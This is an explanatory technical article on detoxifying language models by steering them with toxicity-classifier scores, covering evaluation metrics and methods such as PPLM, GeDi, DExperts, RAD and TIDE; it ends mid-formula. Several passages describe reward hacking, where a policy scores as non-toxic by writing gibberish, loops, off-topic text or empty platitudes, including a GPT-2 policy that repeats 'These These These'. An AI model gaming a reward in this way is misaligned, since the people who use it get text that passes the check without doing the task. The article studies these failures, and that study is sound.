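# Degenerate, evasive and disfluent text from optimizing language models against toxicity scores

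## Toxicity scores as rewards, and how the resulting text is measured

Detoxification is the attempt to make a language model write less abusive text. Language models learn from large amounts of web text, including insults and slurs, which they can reproduce even after a harmless prompt. Researchers therefore steer the model with an automatic classifier that scores its text and a training or sampling procedure that favours text with better scores. This improves the scores, but strong steering may also make the text ungrammatical, repetitive or off-topic, or reduce it to empty polite phrases, and researchers do not agree on why. Much of the controlled evidence comes from GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. The largest has about 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by present standards.

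### From next-word probabilities to a reward

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For every token v in its vocabulary it computes a raw score z(v), the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summed over all tokens u

If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Most of the experiments on detoxification use nucleus sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced. This method keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws only from those tokens.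 With p = 0.9, the example keeps only the first two tokens, with rescaled probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Because every draw is random, the same opening text (the prompt) has many possible continuations.

A toxicity classifier is a separate model that reads a finished text and returns a number. The most widely used in this literature is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will end after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a comment as toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive people out of the conversation. The classifier learns this definition from examples that people have labelled. For one of the public datasets in Jigsaw's *Research*, 5,000 crowd-workers rated about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion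 pages. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a deployed version of the classifier that was trained on 38 million labelled records, most of them in English, and outputs a single value between 0 and 1.

That value is easy to misread as a degree of nastiness. Its makers intend it as a probability: a score of 0.8 should mean that about eight readers in ten would find the comment toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, spell out the consequence. A text at 0.7 need not be any worse than a text at 0.5; the classifier is only more certain about it. A crude but trivial insult can thus outscore a veiled threat. (Even the reading as a probability has critics, among them Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, who deny that the score tracks severity, prevalence or agreement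 among annotators.)

To turn the score into a reward, one flips it. If t(y) is the Perspective score of a text y, then

r(y) = 1 − t(y)

is a toxicity reward: a continuation that scores 0.03 for toxicity earns 0.97. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used Perspective in this way, with 1 for non-toxic and 0 for toxic. Since the score is a probability, a model that moves from a reward of 0.90 to 0.99 has not necessarily become any kinder. It has removed whatever made the classifier hesitate, which may have been a rude word, or merely a subject that turns up in a lot of abusive comments. Grammar, relevance and usefulness do not enter into r at all, except where they happen to shift the toxicity score.

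Fine-tuning, one of two ways to optimize a language model against toxicity scores, changes the model's parameters. In the simplest variant, the researcher continues ordinary training on documents with low toxicity scores, without using a reward. Training on a reward is less direct because the classifier scores whole texts rather than single tokens, and its score does not translate directly into a gradient for the model's parameters. The algorithm therefore repeatedly has the model write texts, scores them with the classifier, and makes the texts that earn higher rewards more probable. The model before this training is called the base model, and the model being trained is called the policy.

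Guided decoding leaves the base model's parameters unchanged and uses a classifier or a second model to adjust its next-token probabilities during generation. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), for example, fine-tunes one helper model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, then adds the difference between their logits to the base model's logits at every step. Guided decoding requires extra computation for every token, which a fine-tuned policy doesn't need once trained, but the user can strengthen, weaken or turn off the guidance at any time.

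### RealToxicityPrompts

Both approaches are usually tested on the dataset released with *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). Gehman and colleagues took sentences from a large collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them with Perspective, and picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all. Toxic text is rare even on the web, so without this stratification almost all the sentences would have been harmless. They then used the first half of each sentence, about twelve tokens on average, as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic, with a score of at least 0.5, and the rest look innocuous.

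The model under test writes 25 continuations of each prompt, by nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 and up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores every one. Two numbers come out:

- Expected maximum toxicity: take the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, and average these maxima over the prompts.
- Toxicity probability: the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations reaches 0.5.

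With three prompts whose worst continuations score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, expected maximum toxicity is 0.5 and toxicity probability is one third.

For the smallest GPT-2 and the non-toxic prompts, Gehman and colleagues found an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. After toxic prompts, the figures rose to 0.75 and 0.88. Size made little difference, and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 0.52 and 0.50 on the non-toxic prompts. A year later, Welbl and colleagues measured 0.47 and 0.44 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on a web corpus with fewer toxic documents. Gehman and colleagues lowered GPT-2's figures to 0.37 and 0.23 just by training it further on non-toxic documents. Many later experiments, including those of Liu and colleagues and Lu and colleagues, use a fixed sample of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the dataset.

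A toxicity probability near one half is possible even when only a small share of the continuations are toxic. If each continuation has a 3% chance of reaching 0.5, independently of the others and equally for all prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 does so is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or 53%. The measures focus on the worst case by design, which makes sense for a product that millions of people will use. But a maximum over 25 continuations depends on the spread of the scores as well as on their average. A policy can lower it by writing less toxic text or by writing much the same harmless text 25 times, and the two toxicity measures do not distinguish between these.

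### Four ways for the text to go wrong

A sound continuation of the harmless prompt "My brother and I argued about the election at dinner, and" might be "neither of us would pass the salt afterwards". This continuation and those below are invented examples, not model output.

| Failure | Invented continuation of the same prompt |
|---|---|
| Disfluency | dinner the of thankful argue brother were kindly table is |
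| Repetition | we had a nice evening, and we had a nice evening, and we had a nice evening |
| Topic avoidance | the tomatoes I planted in April are finally turning red |
| Bland deflection | it is always good to listen and to respect other points of view |

Disfluency is text that is ungrammatical or makes no sense. Repetition can be a loop inside one text, as here, or the same text recurring across many samples. Topic avoidance means leaving the subject of the prompt because text about that subject tends to score as toxic. Quarrels and elections are likely examples of such subjects. Bland deflection is harder to define. The sentence in the table is fluent, inoffensive and vaguely on the subject, but it would fit after almost any disagreement and doesn't address the details of this one. All four would probably earn a high reward from the toxicity scorer.

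Language models also produce repetitive, incoherent and evasive text without detoxification. Holtzman and colleagues got endless loops from an unmodified GPT-2 Large when they searched for the most probable continuation, and incoherent text when they sampled from its full distribution. Bland replies were reported even earlier. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a network on film subtitles, without a toxicity score, and its top answer to "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know" each time. So a loop or an evasive sentence from a detoxified model isn't evidence against the toxicity reward until we know how often the base model produces the same thing under the same sampling method.

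### Measuring fluency, diversity and distance

Counting failures by hand is slow, and most experiments rely on formulas. Output perplexity is the usual stand-in for fluency. A separate language model, often GPT-2 XL, reads the generated text and assigns each of its N tokens a probability q, given the tokens before it:

output perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log q(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) )

Suppose the scoring model gives the four words "pass the salt afterwards" the probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. This means that the model's predictions were roughly as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words each time. If "afterwards" had a probability of 0.5 instead, the perplexity would be 3.8. A single surprising word can therefore raise the perplexity a lot, whether it is a mistake or a good joke.

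Perplexity catches the disfluency of word salad, which scores high, but repetition lowers it. Holtzman and colleagues showed that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, for nearly all the phrases they tried. Suppose the words in "we had a nice evening, and" have an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.1 on their first appearance and 0.8 on each of the next four. The perplexity of the whole loop is then 1.9. Human-written web text had a perplexity of 12.38 under GPT-2 Large in their experiments, and they argue that good generated text should come close to the human value instead of falling as low as possible. *Mirostat* (2020) reports the same pattern in sampling experiments. The logarithm of perplexity has a nearly linear relation to repetition, and when the sampler keeps very few candidate tokens, perplexity drops as the text grows longer and begins to loop. The detoxification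 papers nonetheless present lower perplexity as better, which is reasonable for comparing methods that push perplexity up but risky for any method that might produce loops.

Perplexity also doesn't measure whether the text usefully answers the prompt. A stock phrase about respecting other points of view is very predictable, so it will often score as more fluent than a specific remark about salt. An abrupt change of subject may add a few improbable words at the start, but the text about tomatoes that follows is as predictable as any other. Absolute perplexities also depend on the details of the set-up. Liu and colleagues report 25.45 for GPT-2 Large and Lu and colleagues report 11.31, both with GPT-2 XL as the scoring model, so only comparisons within one experiment are safe.

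Held-out loss looks similar on paper and measures something else. Here the detoxified model itself is on trial, and the text comes from people. If p is the detoxified model's probability for each of the N tokens w of a human-written text that it has not trained on,

held-out loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose someone wrote "they argued about politics" and the base model gives the four words probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25. The average loss per word is 1.50. If detoxification lowers the probability of "argued" to 0.001 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss rises to 2.65. For comparison, the 1.4-billion-parameter model of Welbl and colleagues has a loss of 2.40 per token on ordinary web text before detoxification, which corresponds to a perplexity of 11.

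A rise in held-out loss means that the model assigns lower probability to text that people wrote. This is the only automatic measure here that can reveal that the model has lost coverage of a subject, especially if the researcher computes it separately on texts about that subject. A model with a good held-out loss can still write badly, because the calculation always supplies the preceding words from the human text and so can't show whether the model gets stuck in a loop when it continues its own output.

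For repetition there is distinct-n, which Li and colleagues introduced for n = 1 and n = 2:

distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences / total number of words

The looping continuation in the table has 17 words, with six different words and six different pairs of neighbouring words, so distinct-1 and distinct-2 are both 6/17, or 0.35. The sentence about the salt has eight words, all different, and seven different pairs, which gives 1.0 and 0.88. The word salad scores 1.0 and 0.90. Distinct-n measures only variety, and random words are as varied as text can be, so it has to be used with a measure of fluency. Text length also matters, because longer texts inevitably reuse common words.

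The score also depends on which texts are pooled. Li and colleagues pooled all of a system's replies, so answering a thousand different questions with "I don't know" lowered the score sharply. Liu and colleagues pool the 25 continuations of each prompt and then average over prompts. This version detects a policy that writes nearly the same sentence 25 times, a narrow but safe strategy that the toxicity measures miss. It would not detect a policy that uses the same 25 differently worded platitudes after every prompt in the dataset.

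The last measure compares two models directly, without passing through any particular text. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) ), summed over all tokens v

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If, after "My brother and I", the base model gives "argued" and "talked" probabilities of 0.5 each, while the policy gives them 0.1 and 0.9, then KL(policy ‖ base) is 0.37 and KL(base ‖ policy) is 0.51. The order matters more as the policy becomes more extreme. If the policy's probability for "argued" falls to 0.001, KL(policy ‖ base) rises only to 0.69, and in this example it can never exceed log 2, or 0.693, even if the policy stops using the word. KL(base ‖ policy) is already 2.76 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The first order penalizes a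 policy for writing what the base model would rarely write, while the second penalizes it for no longer writing what the base model would.

Many training methods penalize the policy for this distance with a KL penalty, which can be computed in either order. Lu and colleagues compute it from base to policy, whereas the reinforcement-learning method they compare theirs with penalizes the policy on its own samples, which amounts to computing it from policy to base. KL divergence measures how far a model has moved but not how its text has changed, so the same value can reflect fewer slurs, worse grammar or text that strays from its subject. Small per-token distances also add up, so an average of 0.05 per token comes to 1.0 over a 20-token continuation.

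These formulas detect disfluency and repetition fairly well if perplexity and distinct-n are read together. They detect topic avoidance only indirectly, and bland deflection hardly at all. Human raters can catch some of what the formulas miss. Liu and colleagues showed raters pairs of continuations from different methods and asked which was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more topical. Welbl and colleagues asked whether each text was grammatical, comprehensible, and consistent with the prompt in topic and style. The tomatoes example would score badly on the questions about topic. The line about respecting other points of view could score well on both sets of questions, since neither set measures whether a text has any substance.

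### Four views of the cause

There are four explanations for these failures, and more than one may be correct. The first is that training restrains the policy too little, so it drifts too far from the base model, and a stronger KL penalty would keep its language intact. The second is that reward maximization itself is the problem, because a policy trained only to maximize expected reward ends up putting nearly all its probability on a few high-reward texts, which is known as distribution collapse. The third is that the reward is flawed, because a score that measures only the absence of offence rates an empty answer as highly as a helpful one, or higher. The fourth is that the measurements are unreliable, because the classifier and the fluency formulas make errors, so some of the reported failures and successes are not real.

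## Guided decoding and its cost in fluency

Guided decoding is a good place to start looking for the cause of disfluent text, because it doesn't train the base model further. If guided text turns ungrammatical or repetitive, runaway training cannot be responsible, so the fault must lie in the classifier, in how the method applies it, or in the measurements.

In principle, steering a model away from toxic text should cost almost nothing. Bayes' rule gives the distribution one would want:

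P(text | non-toxic) = P(text) × P(non-toxic | text) / P(non-toxic)

With a perfect classifier, P(non-toxic | text) is 1 for harmless texts and 0 for toxic ones, so the formula removes the toxic continuations and scales up the others in proportion. If 3% of the base model's continuations of a prompt are toxic, the KL divergence KL(new ‖ base) is −log 0.97, or about 0.03, for the entire continuation. The base model could have written any of the remaining texts. Sampling several continuations from the base model and discarding the toxic ones gives the same result.

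Generating whole texts and discarding the toxic ones takes a lot of computation when most continuations of a prompt are toxic, so guided decoding uses a classifier to steer the choice of each token. The classifier then has to score unfinished text, and it makes mistakes. Most methods also give the classifier much more weight than Bayes' rule prescribes, because the prescribed weight reduces toxicity too little.

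### PPLM: following a classifier's gradient

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters by changing its internal state while it wrote. A model of this type stores a record of every token so far (the keys and values of its attention layers) and uses that record to predict the next token. Their method, PPLM, does the following at each step:

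1. A very small classifier reads the model's internal activations and estimates the probability that the text has the desired attribute, for example that it is non-toxic.
2. The program computes the gradient of the log of this probability, which is the direction of change in the stored record that would raise it fastest. It shifts the record a little in that direction and repeats this 3 to 10 times.
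3. The model predicts the next token from the shifted record.

Without further precautions the text soon falls apart. The classifier learned from the activations that real sentences produce, and a gradient can easily find activations that no real sentence produces and that still score well. Dathathri and colleagues warn of "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples" as the text moves into regions of low probability, and they add two brakes. The first is a KL term, which makes each shift also reduce the divergence between the shifted and the original next-token distributions. The second is a fusion of the two distributions:

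P(v) ∝ P_shifted(v)^γ × P_base(v)^(1−γ)

They found that values of γ between 0.8 and 0.95 work well. These values restrain the shift only mildly. With γ = 0.9, a token that the shift has raised from 0.1% to 40% still has a value of 0.22 before rescaling.

Their most informative fluency test concerns sentiment, not toxicity. The program sampled texts in four ways, and annotators rated the texts from 1 (not fluent at all) to 5 (very fluent).

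| Sampling method | Texts with the target sentiment, by human judgement | Human fluency rating | Output perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one sample | 19.3% | 3.54 | 42.1 | 0.75 |
| Base model, best of several samples | 41.5% | 3.65 | 44.6 | 0.76 |
| PPLM, one sample | 39.6% | 2.79 | 41.8 | 0.70 |
| PPLM, best of several samples | 73.7% | 3.29 | 46.6 | 0.77 |

In the two "best of several" rows, the program discarded repetitive samples and kept the one that the classifier scored highest. This selection gave about as much control over sentiment as PPLM's gradients without reducing fluency, as the argument from Bayes' rule predicts. The gradients lowered fluency by three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Perplexity did not reflect this drop, and among the PPLM texts it was higher for those that readers found more fluent.

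Selection helps less when the base model rarely produces the desired text. When the target was a topic such as space or religion, selection raised the share of on-topic texts only from 11.1% to 15.8%. PPLM's gradients raised it to 46.9%, and fluency fell only from 3.60 to 3.39. In such cases a method has to change the model's probabilities, and how much fluency this loses varies with the task.

Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM with a toxicity classifier on two kinds of prompt. After short prompts naming an ethnic or religious group, the share of toxic texts fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". After strings that an algorithm had optimized to provoke racist output, the share fell from 63.6% to 4.6% on average. On the ordinary web sentences of RealToxicityPrompts, Liu and colleagues later found that PPLM lowered the expected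 maximum toxicity of GPT-2 Large only from 0.527 to 0.520, while raising output perplexity from 25.45 to 32.58.

### GeDi and DExperts: multiplying by a ratio

PPLM is also slow, since it has to compute gradients through the whole model for every token. *GeDi* (2020), by Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, avoids this with a class-conditional language model, a helper that has learned to write text of a given class, here toxic or non-toxic. The helper reads the text so far twice, once under each label, and each reading yields a probability for every possible next token. If both classes are equally common to begin with, Bayes' rule turns these into a classification of each candidate token v:

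P(non-toxic | text, v) = P₊ / (P₊ + P₋)

P₊ and P₋ are the helper's probabilities for the text including v under the non-toxic and toxic labels, respectively. The method multiplies the base model's probability for v by this number raised to the power ω, then rescales.

With ω = 1 this is ordinary Bayes' rule, and larger values give the classifier more weight. Suppose the classifier gives two ordinary words a 67% and a 50% chance of being non-toxic. With ω = 1, the first gains a factor of 1.33 over the second. With ω = 10, it gains a factor of almost 18, which can easily reverse the base model's ranking of the two. GeDi also removes some of the worst-scoring candidates. In its own experiments, GeDi picks the most probable token at each step, and it penalizes tokens that have already occurred because the text would otherwise degenerate.

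DExperts, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses two helper models instead of one model with two labels. Its rule, with a weight α, is

new logits = z + α (z⁺ − z⁻)

where z⁺ comes from the non-toxic helper and z⁻ from the toxic one. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the rule multiplies the base probability of every token by (P⁺/P⁻)^α. Liu and colleagues set α to 2. A word that is twice as probable in the non-toxic helper as in the toxic one then gains a factor of 4, and a word that is ten times as probable in the toxic helper loses a factor of 100. A word that both helpers consider equally likely keeps its base probability before the final rescaling, which is why the two helpers come from the same kind of text. What they have in common, such as the style of online comments, mostly cancels out.

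To guard against improbable words, DExperts excludes every token outside the base model's nucleus (p = 0.9) before applying the expert and anti-expert models. These models cannot restore an excluded token, however much they would raise its probability.

Liu and colleagues measured all three methods on the same base model, GPT-2 Large, and also tried two stripped-down variants of their own.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
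|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, toxic helper only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Non-toxic helper alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The figures for PPLM and GeDi come from a paper on a competing method, and PPLM was run on only 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts because it was slow. Still, every method raised perplexity. GeDi more than doubled it while diversity barely changed, so its texts became less predictable without becoming repetitive, as one would expect from improbable word choices.

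Some of the rise in perplexity may come from a change in style. The non-toxic helper, a GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on ordinary online comments, has a perplexity of 40.61 when it writes by itself, probably in part because GPT-2 XL predicts comments less accurately than web pages. Human readers compared pairs of continuations for 120 prompts and judged DExperts at this strength to be as fluent as the base model, even though its perplexity was about seven points higher.

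The variant with only the toxic helper did much worse, with perplexity doubling and dist-3 falling from 0.85 to 0.73. It uses the base model as the non-toxic helper, which turns the rule into (1 + α)z − αz⁻. With α = 2, this triples the base model's logits and subtracts twice those of the toxic helper, so differences in style no longer cancel. Tokens still came only from the base model's nucleus, but that restriction can't help much when the nucleus is large, since it may contain hundreds of tokens that each have a very low probability.

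### RAD: adding a reward to the logits

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, use a rule that comes closest to the toxicity reward of the previous section. Their method, RAD, takes the k most probable next tokens and appends each of them in turn to the text so far. A small reward model then gives each of the k resulting texts a score ρ between 0 and 1, and the program draws the next token from

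softmax(z + βρ)

where β is the weight. Adding βρ to a logit multiplies the token's probability by e^(βρ) before rescaling. For detoxification, the reward model is a GPT-2 Small fine-tuned on two million comments that people had labelled for toxicity. Its training asks it to predict the label of the finished comment from every beginning of that comment, with more emphasis on the longer beginnings.

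In this example, the earlier prompt, "My brother and I argued about the election at dinner, and", has only three candidates for the next word. The probabilities and rewards are invented, and the weight is 10.

| Next word | Base probability | Reward | Factor e^(10 × reward) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.70 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 5.2 | about 2.5% |
| we | 0.29 | 0.6 | 403 | 117 | about 58% |
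| tulips | 0.01 | 0.9 | 8,103 | 81 | about 40% |

It is reasonable for the reward model to give "he" a low score, since the word often introduces an insult in such a sentence. "We" is a sensible alternative and becomes the most probable word. But the probability of "tulips" also rises, from one in a hundred under the base model to two in five. The rule separates harmless words that fit from those that don't only by their base probability, and the factor of 8,103 overwhelms that difference.

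How much guidance favors one candidate over another depends only on the weight multiplied by the difference in their rewards. A gap of 0.7 is large for a single word, but a gap of 0.07 at a weight of 100 has the same effect as a gap of 0.7 at a weight of 10. Deng and Raffel tried weights of up to 300 on GPT-2 Large. At a weight of 100, "tulips" in the example would have a probability of almost 100%. Strong guidance first makes the text odd, and very strong guidance also makes it uniform, because the highest-scoring candidate is chosen almost every time.

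These choices compound over a continuation, although a single odd word does little harm. Suppose three of the 20 positions in a continuation offer a choice like the one above. The base model would then write at least one of the words to which it gives a 1% probability in 3% of its continuations, and the guided model would do so in 78%. If every other token has a probability of 0.1, three such words would raise the perplexity of the continuation from 10 to 14, and eight would raise it to 25.

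This calculation treats the positions as independent, which is probably too optimistic. After "and tulips", the base model is continuing a sentence unlike most of its training data. Its predictions tend to spread over more candidates, and the flatter they are, the more easily the reward can change which token is chosen. The program also never goes back to delete "tulips". It can only look for a next token that keeps the score high, and the reward model was trained only to detect toxicity, so the score doesn't measure whether the sentence can still end sensibly.

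RAD's rule has a connection to reinforcement learning. Among all distributions Q over the candidate tokens, softmax(z + βρ) is exactly the one that maximizes

Σ Q(v) ρ(v) − (1/β) KL(Q ‖ P)

where P is the base distribution over the same candidates. This is average reward minus a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 1/β. In the example, the average reward rises from 0.32 to 0.71, and the KL divergence is 1.78 for a single token. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty seeks a similar compromise for whole texts, and has to approach it through many noisy updates. RAD computes its compromise exactly at every step, so a failure of the optimization cannot explain bad results.

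### The trade-off as the weight and k vary

Deng and Raffel ran RAD on GPT-2 Large with seven weights and two values of k. They scored the texts with the 2023 version of Perspective, which gives the same base model much lower toxicity scores than the 2021 version did, so the toxicity figures below are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues.

| Candidates k | Weight β | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
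|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 0.384 | 0.257 | 11.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.265 | 0.076 | 12.54 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.148 | 0.005 | 13.70 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 19.97 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.267 | 0.069 | 16.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.146 | 0.004 | 18.97 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 32.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

As the weight increases, perplexity rises slowly at first and then steeply. With 20 candidates, raising the weight from 10 to 100 nearly halves expected maximum toxicity and adds about one point of perplexity. Raising it from 100 to 300 reduces toxicity much less and adds six points, or 14 with 50 candidates. Diversity falls at the same time. Repetition alone would have lowered perplexity, so the texts at the highest weight are probably stranger as well as more alike.

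The number of candidates matters because it decides how unlikely a word the reward can promote. Deng and Raffel themselves say that a larger k admits more unlikely words and hurts fluency. The difference between k = 20 and k = 50 is already four points at a weight of 10, so a good part of it must come from the wider choice of words rather than from the reward. By a weight of 300 the difference has grown to 13 points. (Their table also lists perplexities for PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, but these match the figures of Liu and colleagues, whose base model scored 25.45, and so they can't be used to rank RAD against the older methods.)

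The trade-off also appeared in larger base models. Deng and Raffel applied the same small reward model to Meta's 2023 LLaMA models, which range from 7 to 65 billion parameters. On the largest, a weight of 100 lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.337 to 0.232 and raised perplexity from 10.42 to 12.27. A weight of 500 lowered toxicity to 0.133, but perplexity rose to 28.64 and dist-2 fell from 0.80 to 0.70. At the same weight, RAD detoxified LLaMA less than it detoxified GPT-2. Deng and Raffel suspect that the reward model scores some texts incorrectly because LLaMA divides words into tokens differently.

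Fluency can therefore suffer even when the language model isn't trained, so unstable reinforcement learning cannot be the only cause of disfluent text, though it may well make the problem worse. A weight that is too high, combined with a reward that ignores grammar and relevance, is enough to produce odd and repetitive text. These results don't show whether the weight or the reward contributes more. A lower weight limits the damage, and so would a reward that penalized "tulips".

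### TIDE: searching until the score is low enough

RAD applies the same weight to every token, whether or not the text is at risk of becoming toxic. A newer method, from *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026), adjusts its effort to the prompt. It changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, rather than adjusting the next-token probabilities directly. This falls outside guided decoding as defined earlier, but it also steers the output without retraining the model.

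The method, TIDE, treats the language model and the toxicity classifier together as a black box that takes embeddings X and returns a toxicity score Φ(X). It adds random noise Uᵢ to the embeddings, lets the model write a continuation, and checks how the score has changed. With N such trials and a noise scale μ, the estimated gradient is

g = (1/N) Σ [ (Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ ] Uᵢ

Noise that raised the toxicity score counts positively in g and noise that lowered it counts negatively, so moving the embeddings against g should make the continuation less toxic. Eight trials were enough for three of the four models, and 16 were enough for the fourth. TIDE fixes the length of each step, keeps the embeddings within a set angle of the originals, and stops as soon as the continuation scores below 0.5. The altered embeddings still correspond to the same words, so a person reading the prompt would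 see no change.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with three continuations per prompt. They used a temperature of 0.1, which means they divided the logits by 0.1 before the softmax. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 20, 10 and 0, which gives the first token a probability above 99.99%. They measured perplexity with a larger model from the same family. The table compares TIDE with RAD at the weight that brought RAD's perplexity closest to TIDE's. Each cell gives the highest toxicity among the three continuations, averaged over prompts, followed by output perplexity.

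| Model | Base model | RAD | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (2019) | 0.591 / 4.13 | 0.209 / 5.50 | 0.156 / 5.53 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters (2024) | 0.547 / 3.36 | 0.206 / 4.31 | 0.151 / 4.57 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (2025) | 0.341 / 4.28 | 0.275 / 4.41 | 0.144 / 4.20 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters (2024) | 0.572 / 3.54 | 0.194 / 5.19 | 0.184 / 5.21 |

TIDE has the lower toxicity in all four comparisons. On Qwen3, it more than halves toxicity without raising perplexity. On the other three models, the lower toxicity comes with a 34% to 47% rise in perplexity.

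The comparison favours TIDE in one respect, because TIDE uses Perspective scores during its search and its output is then scored with Perspective. To check for this, Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the same continuations with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. TIDE stayed ahead, but its lead shrank to almost nothing on GPT-2 (0.114 against 0.121) and Llama 3.1 (0.123 against 0.127). The lead remained large on Qwen3 (0.091 against 0.237). TIDE's toxicity probability of 0.3% on GPT-2, against 12% for RAD, is also less impressive than it looks, because TIDE's search stops at the same threshold that this measure uses.

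Low perplexity is weak evidence of good writing here. At a temperature of 0.1, the program almost always takes the most probable token, which is close to the procedure that produced endless loops for Holtzman and colleagues. Text with a perplexity of 4 or 5 could be very repetitive, and Saglam and Kalogerias use no other measure of quality. They also repeated the test on GPT-2 Large and Qwen3 at a temperature of 1.0, with 25 continuations per prompt, and averaged eight continuations for each evaluation of the score to reduce noise. On GPT-2, TIDE lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.912 to 0.324, while perplexity rose from 7.66 to 13.98. RAD with a weight of 100 reached 0.366 at a perplexity of 12.22, so neither method was better on both measures. On Qwen3, TIDE's text was far less toxic than RAD's (0.233 against 0.481) at a slightly higher perplexity (7.87 against 7.06).

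The other methods in their comparison show a similar pattern. DeStein, a 2024 method that shifts a model's internal activations, was tested on GPT-2 at the low temperature, where only RAD at its highest weights had lower toxicity. DeStein also more than doubled perplexity, from 4.13 to 8.72. SASA, a 2025 decoding method, had almost no effect on GPT-2 at that temperature because its adjustments were too small to displace a token that had nearly all the probability. On Gemma 2, SASA with a weight of 500 reduced toxicity from 0.547 to 0.283 but raised perplexity from 3.36 to 11.77.

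Excessive steering shows most clearly on BOLD, a set of 23,679 prompts that rarely lead to toxic text. Without steering, GPT-2 Large had an average highest toxicity of 0.059 on these prompts and a perplexity of 4.80. RAD at a weight of 100 lowered toxicity to 0.031 and raised perplexity to 5.17. At a weight of 500, the text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 9.39, but no less toxic, at 0.035. TIDE stopped after a single step on nearly all of these prompts. It lowered toxicity to 0.038 and left perplexity almost unchanged at 4.77.

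## The case for keeping the model close to its starting point

GPT-2 keeps most of its fluency under mild guidance but loses it under strong guidance. The simplest explanation is that the base model already writes fluent, varied text, and detoxification does harm when it moves the model too far from that starting point. People who take this view accept a toxicity reward that ignores grammar and relevance, because the base model already provides both. They use the reward to reduce toxic text and a KL penalty to preserve everything else.

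Removing only the toxic continuations moves the model very little from its starting point, a KL divergence of about 0.03 in the earlier example. A policy with a divergence of 5 or 10 must also have changed a lot that is unrelated to toxicity. Those changes aren't necessarily all bad, but a KL penalty discourages any that don't increase the reward.

### What a policy writes without the penalty

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 models at OpenAI to continue excerpts from books. In one experiment, the reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive the text sounded, with no score for grammar. Training against a toxicity score uses the same set-up with a different target.

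Without a penalty, the policy wrote gibberish, yet its average score corresponded to 99.97% certainty that the text was positive. The paper prints two continuations for each of three unrelated prompts, and all six begin with an exclamation mark followed by "These These These sound flowed instantly". The samples show disfluency, repetition and distribution collapse together.

To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues trained on a modified reward:

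R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

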